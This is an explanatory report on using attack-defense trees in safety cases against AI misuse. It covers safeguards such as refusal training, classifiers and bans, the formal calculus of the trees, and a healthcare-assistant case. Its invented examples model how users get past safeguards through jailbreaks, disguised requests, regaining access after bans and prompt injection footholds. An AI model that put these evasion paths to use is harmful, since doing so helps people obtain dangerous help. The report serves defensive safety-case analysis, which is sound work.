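# Attack-defense trees as evidence in safety cases against AI misuse

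## What attack-defense trees and misuse safety cases are

An attack-defense tree is a diagram from security engineering that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps and shows the defenses against each step and how the attacker might counter them. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power and aviation routinely write safety cases, and since about 2024 researchers and AI developers have been working out what one for an AI model would look like. In some of these safety cases, developers will have to argue that people cannot use the model to do serious harm. An attack-defense tree seems like a natural way to organize that argument, though it is less clear whether it is a good one.

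### Misuse and the safeguards against it

Misuse means deliberately using an AI model to cause harm, as opposed to the model going wrong on its own. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The attackers, whom Anthropic suspected of working for a state, used its coding tool to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organizations, and the model carried out most of the operation by itself. Criminal groups and politically motivated hackers now run similar campaigns. There is less evidence of misuse for biological and chemical weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but it is hard to judge how much material obstacles still hold people back.

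A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help from a model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, give an imaginary developer the following set, which is close to what real ones use:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down requests that might help someone cause large-scale harm.
- Input and output classifiers are separate programs that check each request before the model answers it and each answer before the user sees it, and block whatever looks harmful.
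- Identity checks make it hard for a user to open a new account after losing the old one.
- Account bans shut out users who keep sending suspicious requests, after a suspension and a warning.
- Patching means retraining the model and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer what it should refuse.

Other lists group safeguards differently. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from a research institute, also includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data and testing models before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body, puts rules about who may use a model in a separate category, access control.

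Nearly all of this assumes a hosted model, which stays on the developer's servers while users send it requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it unmonitored and remove its safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall it. Even with hosted models, users still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is why developers layer several safeguards and keep adding new ones. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 with a new classifier. The classifier blocked a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls in over 99% of cases.

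A developer installs a safeguard, someone finds a way around it, and the developer adds another. Security engineers represent such sequences with attack-defense trees, which grew out of a simpler notation called attack trees.

### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller and smaller sub-goals, down to single actions. The root of the tree is the overall goal, and the leaves are the actions that the diagram does not break down further. The security engineer Bruce Schneier popularized the method in a 1999 magazine article, after filing a patent application on it in December 1996.

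The first example in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) is a safe. An attacker can open it by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting it open, or making sure the installer fits it badly. Any one of these is enough, so "open the safe" is an OR node, which the attacker achieves by achieving at least one of its children. To learn the combination, the attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which requires the attacker both to listen in on a conversation and to get the owner to say the combination during it. "Eavesdrop" is therefore an AND node, which the attacker achieves only by achieving all of its children.

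An attribute is a quantity, such as time, cost or probability, that the analyst sets on the leaves of the tree and then calculates for the root. The calculation works from the bottom up, combining the values of each node's children to get the value of that node. When the attribute is cost, an OR node has the cost of its cheapest child, because a sensible attacker picks the cheapest option, and an AND node has the total cost of its children.

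In Schneier's example, which uses made-up numbers, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire someone to make threats instead. Spending more on one defense helps only until another attack becomes the cheapest, and the tree shows when that happens. It also shows when to stop adding defenses. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the owner can ignore any attack that costs more than that.

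The same article has a less artificial example, a tree of ways to read a message encrypted with the e-mail program PGP. At the time, people worried about the length of the encryption keys. The tree showed that an attacker would have little reason to attack the encryption, because planting a program that records the victim's keystrokes is much easier.

### Why the trees acquired defenses

In the safe example, the pay raise changes a number on a leaf but does not appear in the diagram, so a later reader cannot tell why the number changed. Schneier's patent text did allow node values to represent defenses as well as attacks, but a value is not a step in a sequence, so the tree cannot show an attacker responding to it.

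An attack-defense tree is an attack tree that also contains defenses, and attacks on those defenses, at any level. Barbara Kordy, Sjouke Mauw, Saša Radomirović and Patrick Schweitzer introduced it in 2010 and developed it in a longer journal article. In *Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2012) explain that they extended attack trees because the security of anything valuable keeps changing, as better defenses lead to better attacks. An analyst who records only the attacks cannot work out which defense is the best value for money, because each defense changes what the attacker has to do next. The analyst also cannot decide whether an expensive measure from years ago is still necessary.

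Their worked example is a company that stores other firms' data. Part of the tree concerns the building, where intruders can force the locks or get hold of a key, and where the company has therefore hired a guard. Written as an outline, that part looks like this:

- Defense: a security guard watches the building.
  - Attack: defeat the guard, in any one of these ways:
    - bribe him;
    - overpower him, which takes both outnumbering him and using weapons;
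    - steal his keys.
  - Defense against all of these attacks: video cameras that someone watches from elsewhere.

"Defeat the guard" is an OR node and "overpower him" is an AND node, just as in a plain attack tree. But an attack-defense tree also alternates attacks with defenses, so it can show that the guard, who carries the keys to every room, has become a way in. Another branch shows a similar history for passwords. People chose ordinary words, so attackers tried the words in the dictionary. Companies then required complicated passwords, and employees began to write them on notes or reuse them on weaker systems.

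The outline ends at the cameras because the example ends there. An attacker could cut the cameras' power, and the company could then install a battery. Kordy and colleagues call their scenario obviously incomplete and easy to extend.

### Safety cases

Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that a plant or vehicle was safe by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to think through the safety of the whole system, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). The alternative was the safety case, in which a company must argue, in whatever way suits the system, that the outcome is acceptable. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case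 Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses almost the same definition for AI.

The argument consists of claims, which are statements that need support from further claims beneath them or directly from evidence such as test results. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate, and much of a reviewer's work is looking for defeaters. The top claim is about risk and can be quite precise. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. The case must also state its scope, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running.

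Some critics argue that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very difficult to write and about as difficult to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues stated that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for advanced AI.

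A developer can make two main arguments that its model is safe from misuse. In an inability argument, the developer uses tests of the model's capabilities to argue that it is not capable enough to help anyone do serious harm. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could help, but argues that safeguards keep harmful users from getting that help. These two arguments simplify a longer list in *Safety Cases* (2024), which was written for AI systems that might themselves cause a catastrophe. That list consists of inability, control (measures around the system prevent the catastrophe), trustworthiness (the system behaves well although it could do harm) and deference (credible AI advisors vouch for the system). The safeguards argument draws mostly on control, although refusal training is closer to trustworthiness because it works on the model's own behavior.

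The inability argument is much easier to make than the safeguards argument, but developers of the strongest models are increasingly unable to make it. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, tests have confirmed that the model gives meaningful help toward harm without safeguards, so only the safeguards argument remains. In practice, developers lose the inability argument before tests confirm this, because they bear the burden of proof. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. By November 2026, the dependence on safeguards was explicit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which Anthropic gives as the reason it can offer Fable to everyone.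 Organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

Nobody can promise that a safeguard will stop every user forever, so the safeguards argument usually depends on the evasion cost, the time or money that a user must spend to get past the safeguards. A developer can measure this with a red team, a group of people or programs it engages to find and measure weaknesses in the safeguards by trying to defeat them. If the evasion cost is more than the people who want to do harm would spend, most of them will give up or do without the model. The developer ultimately cares about uplift, which is how much the model's availability increases the risk of harm.

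### The tree inside the case

Under this proposal, the tree lists the ways to misuse the model, and the safety case is the argument that each of them is blocked or would require too many resources. No published misuse safety case appears to do this. The most detailed one, the example from Clymer and colleagues, uses red-team measurements in a numerical model of risk, without any tree.

The material would fit the notation well enough. For example, a user looking for a jailbreak trips the classifiers, and the developer bans the account. The user opens another account, the developer demands proof of identity, and the user looks for someone else's. These alternating moves follow the same pattern as the guard and the cameras. Layered safeguards can be shown as an AND node, since the user must get past the refusal training and both classifiers, while the many ways of disguising a request form an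 OR node.

An attack-defense tree describes how an attacker succeeds, while a safety case argues that the attacker does not, so a developer using a tree in a safety case has to read it in reverse. At an OR node, the attacker needs only one child to work, so the developer must show that every child fails. At an AND node, the attacker needs every child to work, so the developer only has to show that one fails. Kordy and colleagues do let an analyst put a defender's goal at the root, such as the confidentiality of stored data. This brings the tree closer to a safety case, but the tree still doesn't supply the argument. It can list cameras as a defense, for example, but the reasons to believe that the cameras work would have to come from the safety case.

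Reading the tree in reverse also makes its gaps more serious. An attacker or a red team can use a tree that shows one good path and omits the rest, but a developer who argues that every path fails needs completeness, meaning that the tree contains every path to the root goal. The objection about missing paths is therefore that the argument covers only the attacks somebody thought to draw, and Schneier himself admitted that there is always a chance of having forgotten one. The objection about invented probabilities is that the calculation produces an exact-looking figure at the root even when the numbers on the leaves are guesses.

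## What the formal theory defines and what it can calculate

The trees for the safe and the guarded building are small enough to check by eye. A tree for a deployed model might have a hundred nodes, and two careful analysts could get different answers from it. Since about 2005, researchers, many of them at the universities of Luxembourg and Twente, have worked out what these trees mean, which calculations on them are valid, and how to do those calculations quickly by computer. The results are mathematical, so they apply equally to trees about burglary and trees about jailbreaks.

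### The tree as a true-or-false function

In the definition that Kordy and colleagues use, every node belongs either to the attacker or to the defender. A node's sub-goals are of its own type, but it can also have one child of the opposite type, which is a countermeasure. The countermeasure can itself be an OR node with many defenses under it, so this limit doesn't restrict the number of defenses. A node without sub-goals is a basic action, which a player either carries out or doesn't.

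Whether the root goal succeeds then depends only on which basic actions the two players carry out. In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) write this dependence as a "structure function", which takes the defender's and attacker's actions as inputs and assigns true or false to every node. A basic action is true if its player carries it out. AND and OR nodes work as before. A node with a countermeasure is true if its own goal is true and the countermeasure is false.

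For the security guard in the data center, the rules give this formula:

*guard works = guard present AND NOT [ (bribe OR (outnumber AND weapons) OR steal keys) AND NOT cameras ]*

If a thief steals the keys and there are no cameras, the part in square brackets is true and the guard fails. If there are cameras, that part is false whatever the thief does, so the guard works.

Cameras never fail in this formula, which is a serious limitation if they are to be replaced with a classifier. Kordy and colleagues offer a version in which each action has one of three values: ineffective, partially effective or fully effective. An AND node takes the lowest value among its children, and an OR node takes the highest. A fully effective jailbreak against a partially effective classifier is rated partially effective. That is closer to the truth, but "partially effective" could mean that the classifier stops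 half of all attempts or all but one in a million.

Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer proved in *Computational Aspects of Attack–Defense Trees* that adding defenses doesn't make true-or-false questions harder for a computer to answer. An extra attack never hurts the attacker, and neither does removing a defense. An analyst can therefore replace each defense with its absence, so that "no cameras" becomes one more thing the attacker needs, and the result behaves like an ordinary attack tree. Algorithms for attack trees then work on attack-defense trees without changes. The proof requires that no basic action belongs to both the attacker and the defender.

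### One drawing, several meanings

In an example from Kordy and colleagues, an attacker has to open three doors with the same key. The analyst draws an AND node with three copies of "open door" under it. One copy would be enough to determine whether the attack is possible, because an attacker who can open one of the doors can open them all. All three copies matter when calculating how long the attack takes, because each door takes time to open.

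The theory therefore doesn't give a tree one fixed meaning. It offers several semantics, which are rules for when two trees count as the same scenario, and the analyst has to choose one before calculating anything. Under the true-or-false semantics, a repeated action counts once. Under the multiset semantics, every copy counts. (A multiset is a collection that can hold the same thing several times.)

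The multiset semantics also turns the tree into a list of all the ways one player can succeed. Each entry contains the actions that player must carry out and the actions the other player must not. If a defense against a jailbreak needs both a classifier and a human reviewer, the list has two entries: the jailbreak with no classifier, and the jailbreak with no reviewer.

The choice can depend on facts that the tree doesn't show. Suppose a user needs three forbidden answers, and an analyst draws this as an AND node with three copies of "find a jailbreak". If one jailbreak gets all three answers, the user only has to find it once, and counting every copy makes the attack look three times as slow as it is. If the developer patches each jailbreak as soon as someone uses it, the user has to find three.

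### Calculating from the bottom up

Schneier's rule for cost is one case of a general recipe, in which the analyst chooses one operation for OR nodes and another for AND nodes and then works up from the leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give the operations for the most common questions:

| Question about the attacker | At an OR node | At an AND node | Still valid if a step appears in two places? |
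|---|---|---|---|
| Least cost | smallest | sum | no |
| Least time, one step after another | smallest | sum | no |
| Least time, all steps at once | smallest | largest | yes |
| Least skill | smallest | largest | yes |
| Probability of the likeliest single attack | largest | product | no |
| Probability that at least one attack works | p + q − pq | product | no |

For a question about the attacker, defense nodes swap the two operations. The defender's OR node uses the attacker's AND operation, because the attacker has to beat both defenses when either one could stop the attack. The defender's AND node uses the attacker's OR operation, because a defense that needs two parts working together fails if the attacker beats one of them. A defense that the attacker cannot answer has an infinite cost.

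Kordy and colleagues give the example of an attack that takes two actions, costing 5 and 7, and meets a defense the attacker can disable for 6. The least cost is 5 + 7 + min(6, ∞) = 18. If the analyst writes the first action twice, the tree keeps the same meaning under the true-or-false semantics, but the calculated cost rises to 23. Cost is incompatible with that semantics because two trees with the same meaning can get different values. Kordy and colleagues proved that cost, time and skill are compatible with the multiset semantics, so trees with the same meaning under it always get the same value.

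The bottom-up calculation is guaranteed to give the right answer if the diagram is a true tree, with no step in two places, and the AND operation distributes over the OR operation, as addition does over taking the minimum: a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c). An attacker who pays for a first step and then takes the cheaper of two continuations pays the same as one who prices both complete attacks and picks the cheaper. Mauw and Oostdijk proved this result in 2005, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues later gave a more direct proof. Under these conditions, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

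Some natural questions fail the second condition. One is how much it would cost to defend against every attack, which a developer would want to know. Suppose an attack needs step *a* and then either *b* or *c*, and that blocking these steps costs 5, 3 and 4 respectively. Working up the tree gives min(5, 3 + 4) = 5. Adding the lowest cost of stopping *a* with *b* to the lowest cost of stopping *a* with *c* gives 3 + 4 = 7. The correct total is 5 if blocking *a* once stops both attacks, and 7 if the developer has to pay for each attack separately.

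The last row of the table also fails the second condition, but the bottom-up calculation still works there for a different reason. The formula p + q − pq is the ordinary rule for the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. It is exact on a true tree as long as the leaves are independent. That is a strong assumption about safeguards, since one well-disguised request may get past several of them at once.

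### An invented example

The following tree has made-up numbers. Each leaf has the hours of work that the step takes and the probability that it succeeds.

- Root (OR): a user gets one full forbidden answer.
  - Path A (AND): get the answer from an ordinary account.
    - Pass the refusal training: 10 hours, probability 0.5.
    - Pass the output classifier: 40 hours, probability 0.1.
    - Regain access after a ban: 5 hours, probability 0.8.
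  - Path B: use an account that is exempt from the safeguards: 30 hours, probability 0.05.

The operations in the previous table give four different answers for the root, or rather three, because two of them happen to agree:

| Question | Path A | Path B | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least time, one step after another | 55 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Least time, all steps at once | 40 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
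| Probability of the likeliest single path | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability that some path works, if all steps are independent | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.088 |

The last figure, 8.8%, is one minus the chance that both paths fail, or 1 − 0.96 × 0.95. A developer who wanted to sound reassuring could report 5% and a critic could report 8.8%, both correctly calculated from the same tree. The 5% applies to a user who tries only the better path, while the 8.8% applies to one who is willing to try both, which can take up to 85 hours. Reporting 8.8% together with 30 hours would therefore combine figures that don't apply to the same user.

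Both figures are also for a single user. If fifty people each tried both paths, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got the answer would be 1 − 0.912⁵⁰, or about 99%.

Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, found in their case studies that people who drew trees and people who did the mathematics often understood the quantities differently. "What are the costs of the scenario?" seems a perfectly good question, but it leaves open whose costs, and whether the least, the greatest or the average. They concluded that a question about one player needs four parts:

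- the notion, such as cost, time or skill;
- the modality, such as least, greatest or average;
- the owner, meaning the player whose cost or time it is;
- the execution, such as whether steps happen in turn or at once, and whether the player can reuse tools.

In the calculation, the modality determines the operation for choosing one option, the execution determines the operation for carrying out all of them, and the owner determines which operation applies to each kind of node.

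Their own example, a tree of ways to attack a server, treats a firewall as a perfect defense in one calculation and a rather poor one in another. An insider needs a connection to the internal network (€100) and a colleague's password (€200), a thief can steal the machine (€400), and an outsider can attack through the internet unless there is a firewall. To calculate the attacker's least cost, the analyst assumes the firewall blocks the outsider completely and deletes that branch, which gives €300. To calculate the probability of success, they give every action a probability of 0.4, including the firewall. The outsider then gets through with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the attack succeeds by at least one route with probability 0.62. A developer could easily treat an output classifier the same way, quoting the hours an attack would take from a calculation in which the classifier never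 fails.

The word "time" is also ambiguous in the invented example. The figure of 30 hours holds only if path B works, and the probability of that is only 0.05. If the hours on each leaf are instead the time for one attempt, and the user can repeat any step until it works, a step with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. Path B then takes 30 / 0.05 = 600 hours on average, while path A takes 10 / 0.5 + 40 / 0.1 + 5 / 0.8, or about 426 hours. The evasion cost rises from 30 hours to about 426, and path A becomes the quicker one. A red team that reports "40 hours to pass the classifier" would have to say whether it means the time for one attempt or the average time to a success.

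The steps in the example also have an order that the AND node doesn't show, since nobody can regain access before being banned. This makes "all steps at once" a poor question for path A. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues handle order with a third kind of node, a sequential AND, whose children must succeed from left to right. They proved that a bottom-up calculation still works on true trees with such nodes. They left open the problem of finding an efficient method for diagrams with both ordered and shared steps.

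### Which defense to buy first

So far the tree has given the attacker's time for a fixed set of safeguards. A developer also has to decide which safeguards to pay for. Suppose there are two options, again with invented numbers. A stronger output classifier costs 10 and raises the time for that step from 40 to 200 hours. Identity checks cost 5 and raise the time for path B from 30 to 100 hours.

| Defenses bought | Price | Path A | Path B | Attacker's least time |
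|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Identity checks | 5 | 55 hours | 100 hours | 55 hours |
| Stronger classifier | 10 | 215 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Both | 15 | 215 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |

The stronger classifier alone doesn't delay the attacker. It makes one step take five times as long, but path B was already faster and still takes 30 hours. The Pareto front is (0, 30), (5, 55) and (15, 100), where the first number is the price and the second is the attacker's time in hours. For each of these options, no other option is both at least as cheap and at least as hard for the attacker. A developer with a budget of 10 should therefore spend only 5.

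The classifier is still useful because it adds 45 hours once the identity checks are in place. A safeguard's value depends on the rest of the tree, so a developer can't measure it once and treat it as fixed. It also depends on the leaf values, which may be only guesses. If path B took 60 hours instead of 30 without identity checks, the identity checks alone would add no hours, and the classifier would be the better safeguard to add first.

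Copae and colleagues at the University of Twente published algorithms in 2025 that find the Pareto front for any attack-defense tree. Earlier methods usually gave values only to the attacker's actions. The new method carries a list of (price, time) pairs up the tree instead of a single number. In the example, path A has the list (0, 55), (10, 215) and path B has (0, 30), (5, 100). At the OR node, the algorithm combines each pair from A with each pair from B. It adds the prices, because the developer has to defend both paths without knowing which one the attacker will take, and keeps the smaller time, because the attacker will take the quicker path. It then discards any pair that is worse than another, here (10, 30), and passes the rest up the tree.

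With two defenses, this saves no work over trying all four combinations. With thirty defenses there are more than a billion combinations, and throwing out bad pairs early saves a great deal of work. But it doesn't always help. Copae and colleagues construct a tree in which every combination of defenses is on the front, so each new defense doubles the length of the list.

In the formal notation, a defense blocks an attack completely unless the attacker can counter it. The example's invented defenses only slow the attacker down, but the notation can still represent them. The analyst draws the stronger classifier as a countermeasure to "pass the output classifier" and adds an attack on it, "adapt to the stronger classifier", which takes 160 hours. The step then takes 40 + 160 = 200 hours. Identity checks are drawn the same way, with a counterattack that takes 70 hours.

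The method assumes that the defender puts every defense in place first, and that the attacker then sees them all and chooses the best response. This is a fairly good assumption for a safety case, since it errs toward overestimating what the attacker knows. But it suits a classifier better than patching or account bans, because a developer only patches a jailbreak or bans an account after seeing what the attacker did. Copae and colleagues leave changing behavior over time to future work, along with defenses that sometimes fail, which include most misuse safeguards.

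### Steps that appear twice

Real attacks often use the same resource or technique at several points, such as a stolen account or a trick for disguising a request. The diagram then has a node with more than one parent. Security engineers mostly still call it a tree, although it isn't one in the mathematical sense. On such a diagram, the bottom-up calculation can give wrong answers to several common questions, including the least cost of an attack.

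*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives a small example in which an intruder must pass a turnstile and then a locked door to get into an office. At the turnstile, the intruder can distract the guard for $30 or use a forged badge that costs $100. At the door, the intruder can follow an employee in for $80 or use the forged badge. The bottom-up calculation takes the cheaper option at each point and gets 30 + 80 = $110. But one forged badge opens both, so the intruder can get in for $100. The calculation misses this because it compares the options at the turnstile and the door separately, and the badge is the more expensive option at each.

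The $110 would be correct if the intruder lost the badge at the turnstile and had to forge another. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg point out that researchers have built several mutually incompatible theories on these different readings. Their framework, from November 2025, covers both readings. It gets the $100 by keeping more information as it works up the tree. It records the least cost of passing neither barrier ($0), only the door ($80), only the turnstile ($30), and both ($100).

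When calculating the least cost or least time of an attack, counting a shared step twice can only overestimate the result. In a safety case, this error makes the developer's system look safer than it is. In the invented tree, suppose that a user could also spend 45 hours finding one disguise that defeats both the refusal training and the output classifier. The bottom-up calculation compares 45 hours with 10 at one step and with 40 at the other, excludes the disguise both times, and leaves path A at 55 hours. The true minimum is 50 hours, with 45 for the disguise and 5 for regaining access.

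The bottom-up calculation still works for finding the least skill an attacker needs, and for finding the shortest attack time when steps are done at the same time. In both cases the AND operation takes the largest value, and the largest of 3 and 3 is still 3, so counting a step twice does not change the result. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that the calculation works whenever repeating a value changes nothing under either the AND or the OR operation, and adding unnecessary steps to an attack never makes it better for the attacker.

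For the other questions they use a binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the basic actions. No path through the flowchart asks about the same action twice, so no path can charge for it twice. For the office, the flowchart could go like this:

1. Does the intruder forge a badge? If yes, pay $100, and the attack succeeds. If no, go on.
2. Does the intruder distract the guard? If no, the attack fails. If yes, pay $30 and go on.
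3. Does the intruder follow an employee in? If no, the attack fails. If yes, pay $80, and the attack succeeds.

The cheapest successful attack costs $100. Finding it is the same problem as finding the shortest route on a map of one-way streets, which computers do very fast. Copae and colleagues extended the method to trees with defenses. In their flowchart, all the questions about defenses come before any about attacks, because the attacker chooses last. Each question has a list of pairs, each made up of a defense cost and an attack cost, instead of a single number.

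Both methods have been tried on a tree of ways to steal money from a bank account, through a cash machine or online banking. One step, phishing, gives the thief both the username and the password. Each point on the front pairs the bank's spending with the cost of the thief's cheapest attack. Counting phishing twice gives (0, 90), (30, 150), (50, 165), while counting it once gives (0, 80), (20, 90), (50, 140). With the correct count, the cheapest attack on an undefended account costs 80 rather than 90, and the bank's best first purchase changes from one costing 30 to one costing 20. Double-counting a step can therefore lead a defender to overestimate the cost of an attack and buy the wrong defense.

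Flowcharts can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that the underlying problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every diagram with shared steps. The size of the flowchart depends heavily on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is also NP-hard. An analyst can often save a lot of work by separately calculating any part of the diagram that shares no steps with the rest.

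The algorithms run fast enough for most purposes. Copae and colleagues tested them on randomly generated trees of up to 325 nodes, using Python on an ordinary desktop computer. On the largest trees, the flowchart method took roughly a thousand seconds. The bottom-up method, where it was valid, took about a thousandth of a second. Trying every combination of attacks and defenses took close to three hours on some trees with fewer than 50 nodes.

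Researchers who tested the calculation generated trees at random because they found few real ones. Most published attack-defense trees have fewer than 100 nodes, and owners of larger ones tend to keep them confidential. Random trees may be easier or harder to evaluate than those an analyst would draw for a language model. Still, a developer whose tree has a few hundred nodes could rerun the whole calculation after every change to the safeguards, so computing power is unlikely to stop anyone from using these trees.

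### The tree as a game

For true-or-false questions, an attack-defense tree is equivalent to a game in which two players take turns choosing branches until one wins and the other loses. *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2010) proves that each can be converted into the other without changing who wins.

Most of the conversion is straightforward. An OR node becomes a choice by the player who owns it, and a countermeasure becomes the other player's choice of whether to use it. AND nodes are harder to convert because a player picks one move at a time and cannot pick all the sub-goals. Kordy and colleagues convert an AND node into a choice by the opponent, who picks any one sub-goal for the owner to achieve. The outcome is the same, because an owner who can achieve whichever sub-goal the opponent picks can achieve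 all of them. On path A of the invented example, a developer playing this game would pick the output classifier if that was the step the user couldn't manage.

The result gives "the system resists attack" a precise meaning, which is that the defender has a winning strategy. Such a strategy must work against everything the attacker could do in the game, including moves that no red team has tried. This is a much stronger claim than "nobody has broken it yet", and a developer needs it to argue in a safety case that every path fails.

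The games don't represent the resources an attack takes, so they can't describe an attacker who could win but gives up because it takes too long. Most safeguards arguments depend on attackers giving up for this reason. The games also make one player's win always the other's loss, although a failed attack can still do damage. Finally, they assume that neither player has secrets, but with a hosted model, the user doesn't know what the classifiers detect and the developer doesn't know which users mean harm. Kordy and colleagues list extensions to address all three limitations as future work.

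### What the proofs cover

Each of these theorems states that, for a given tree with given values on its leaves, an algorithm returns the value that the definitions assign to the root. An auditor who has the tree can therefore check all of the arithmetic, which is more than one can do for many kinds of safety argument. But the theorems don't show whether the tree is accurate. Suppose the invented example omits a third path, which yields the forbidden answer in 12 hours and which neither defense affects. The attacker's least time is then 12 hours whatever the developer buys, so the only sensible option is to buy nothing. Given the tree without that path, the algorithm still returns (0, 30), (5, 55) and (15, 100), and the proof of its correctness still holds.

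## Trees drawn for AI systems and tests of how people read them

The calculations so far start from a finished tree with a number on every leaf. Few researchers have drawn such a tree and found its numbers for a system built on a language model. The fullest attempt is *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, in which Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew attack-defense trees for a healthcare assistant, scored the paths and compared several sets of defenses. Their attackers target patients and medical records rather than trying to get harmful answers from the assistant, so a misuse tree would look different, but the analyst would face many of the same problems.

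### A healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew trees for an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The assistant is a representative design, not a particular hospital's system. A web application takes the question, and a program called the orchestrator plans the steps, fetches health records, calls outside tools such as translators, and passes the material to the language model. There is one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to the records. Every node comes from a catalogue of threats that Nagaraja and Bahsi had compiled earlier, partly from public lists of attacks.

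Most paths have two parts joined by a sequential AND node. These are preconditions, which are what an attacker needs first, and execution, which is the attack itself. In prompt injection, for example, the attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. The attacker first needs a way to reach the model's input, and the tree lists five ways under an OR node.

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard method for grading flaws in software on a scale from 0 to 10. Public databases list CVSS scores for many thousands of known flaws. One part of the score, exploitability, describes how easily an attacker can use the flaw:

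*exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction*

Each factor has two to four possible values. The attack vector describes how close the attacker must get to the machine, from anywhere on the internet to physical contact. Complexity is either low or high. The attacker may need no account, an ordinary account or an administrator's account, and may or may not need a legitimate user to act, for example by clicking a link. A low-complexity attack over the internet that needs no account and no action by a user gets the highest possible value, 3.89.

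For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a published flaw that resembled the step and copied its values. If several flaws fitted, they took the easiest to exploit, and if none did, they adapted the values of a similar one. The five footholds for prompt injection got these scores:

- take over a user's computer: 3.89
- take over a user's account: 2.84
- be a malicious user: 2.84
- intercept the web traffic: 2.22
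- steal an access key: 2.07

The scores combine as in the bottom-up calculation for least skill, except that a higher score means an easier attack. An OR node therefore takes the highest score among its children, and an AND node takes the lowest. Nagaraja and Bahsi add their own rule that the execution step has low complexity if most of its preconditions have low complexity, and high complexity otherwise.

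In the prompt injection path, the foothold and the injection each score 3.89, so the whole path scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for the damage at the root and rounding up gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

A defense changes the factors on a leaf. Two-step login, for example, raises the privileges needed to take over an account, which cuts that score from 2.84 to 1.23. Nagaraja and Bahsi tried four packages of defenses against prompt injection, and graded the cost of each defense from 1 (very low) to 4 (high):

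| Defenses | Foothold | Injection | Whole path | Severity | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie each session to the user's own device | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Secure all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up and filter prompts | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Secure all five footholds, and have a person approve important actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

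Securing all five footholds helps most, while securing only one helps a little because the attacker moves to the next easiest. For a hospital that can't change its infrastructure, Nagaraja and Bahsi recommend the prompt filters as a practical alternative. They find that human approval doesn't improve the score once the footholds are secure, but still see it as a last resort for important clinical actions. They conclude that many threats exploit the same few weak points, so defenses placed there can block several at once.

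The cost column is of limited use because its levels describe single defenses, and nobody has added them up. The second package is listed at "2–3" and the first at "3", even though the second contains everything in the first plus defenses for the other four footholds. An algorithm like that of Copae and colleagues, which finds the best options at each cost, would need a total.

### What the scores measure

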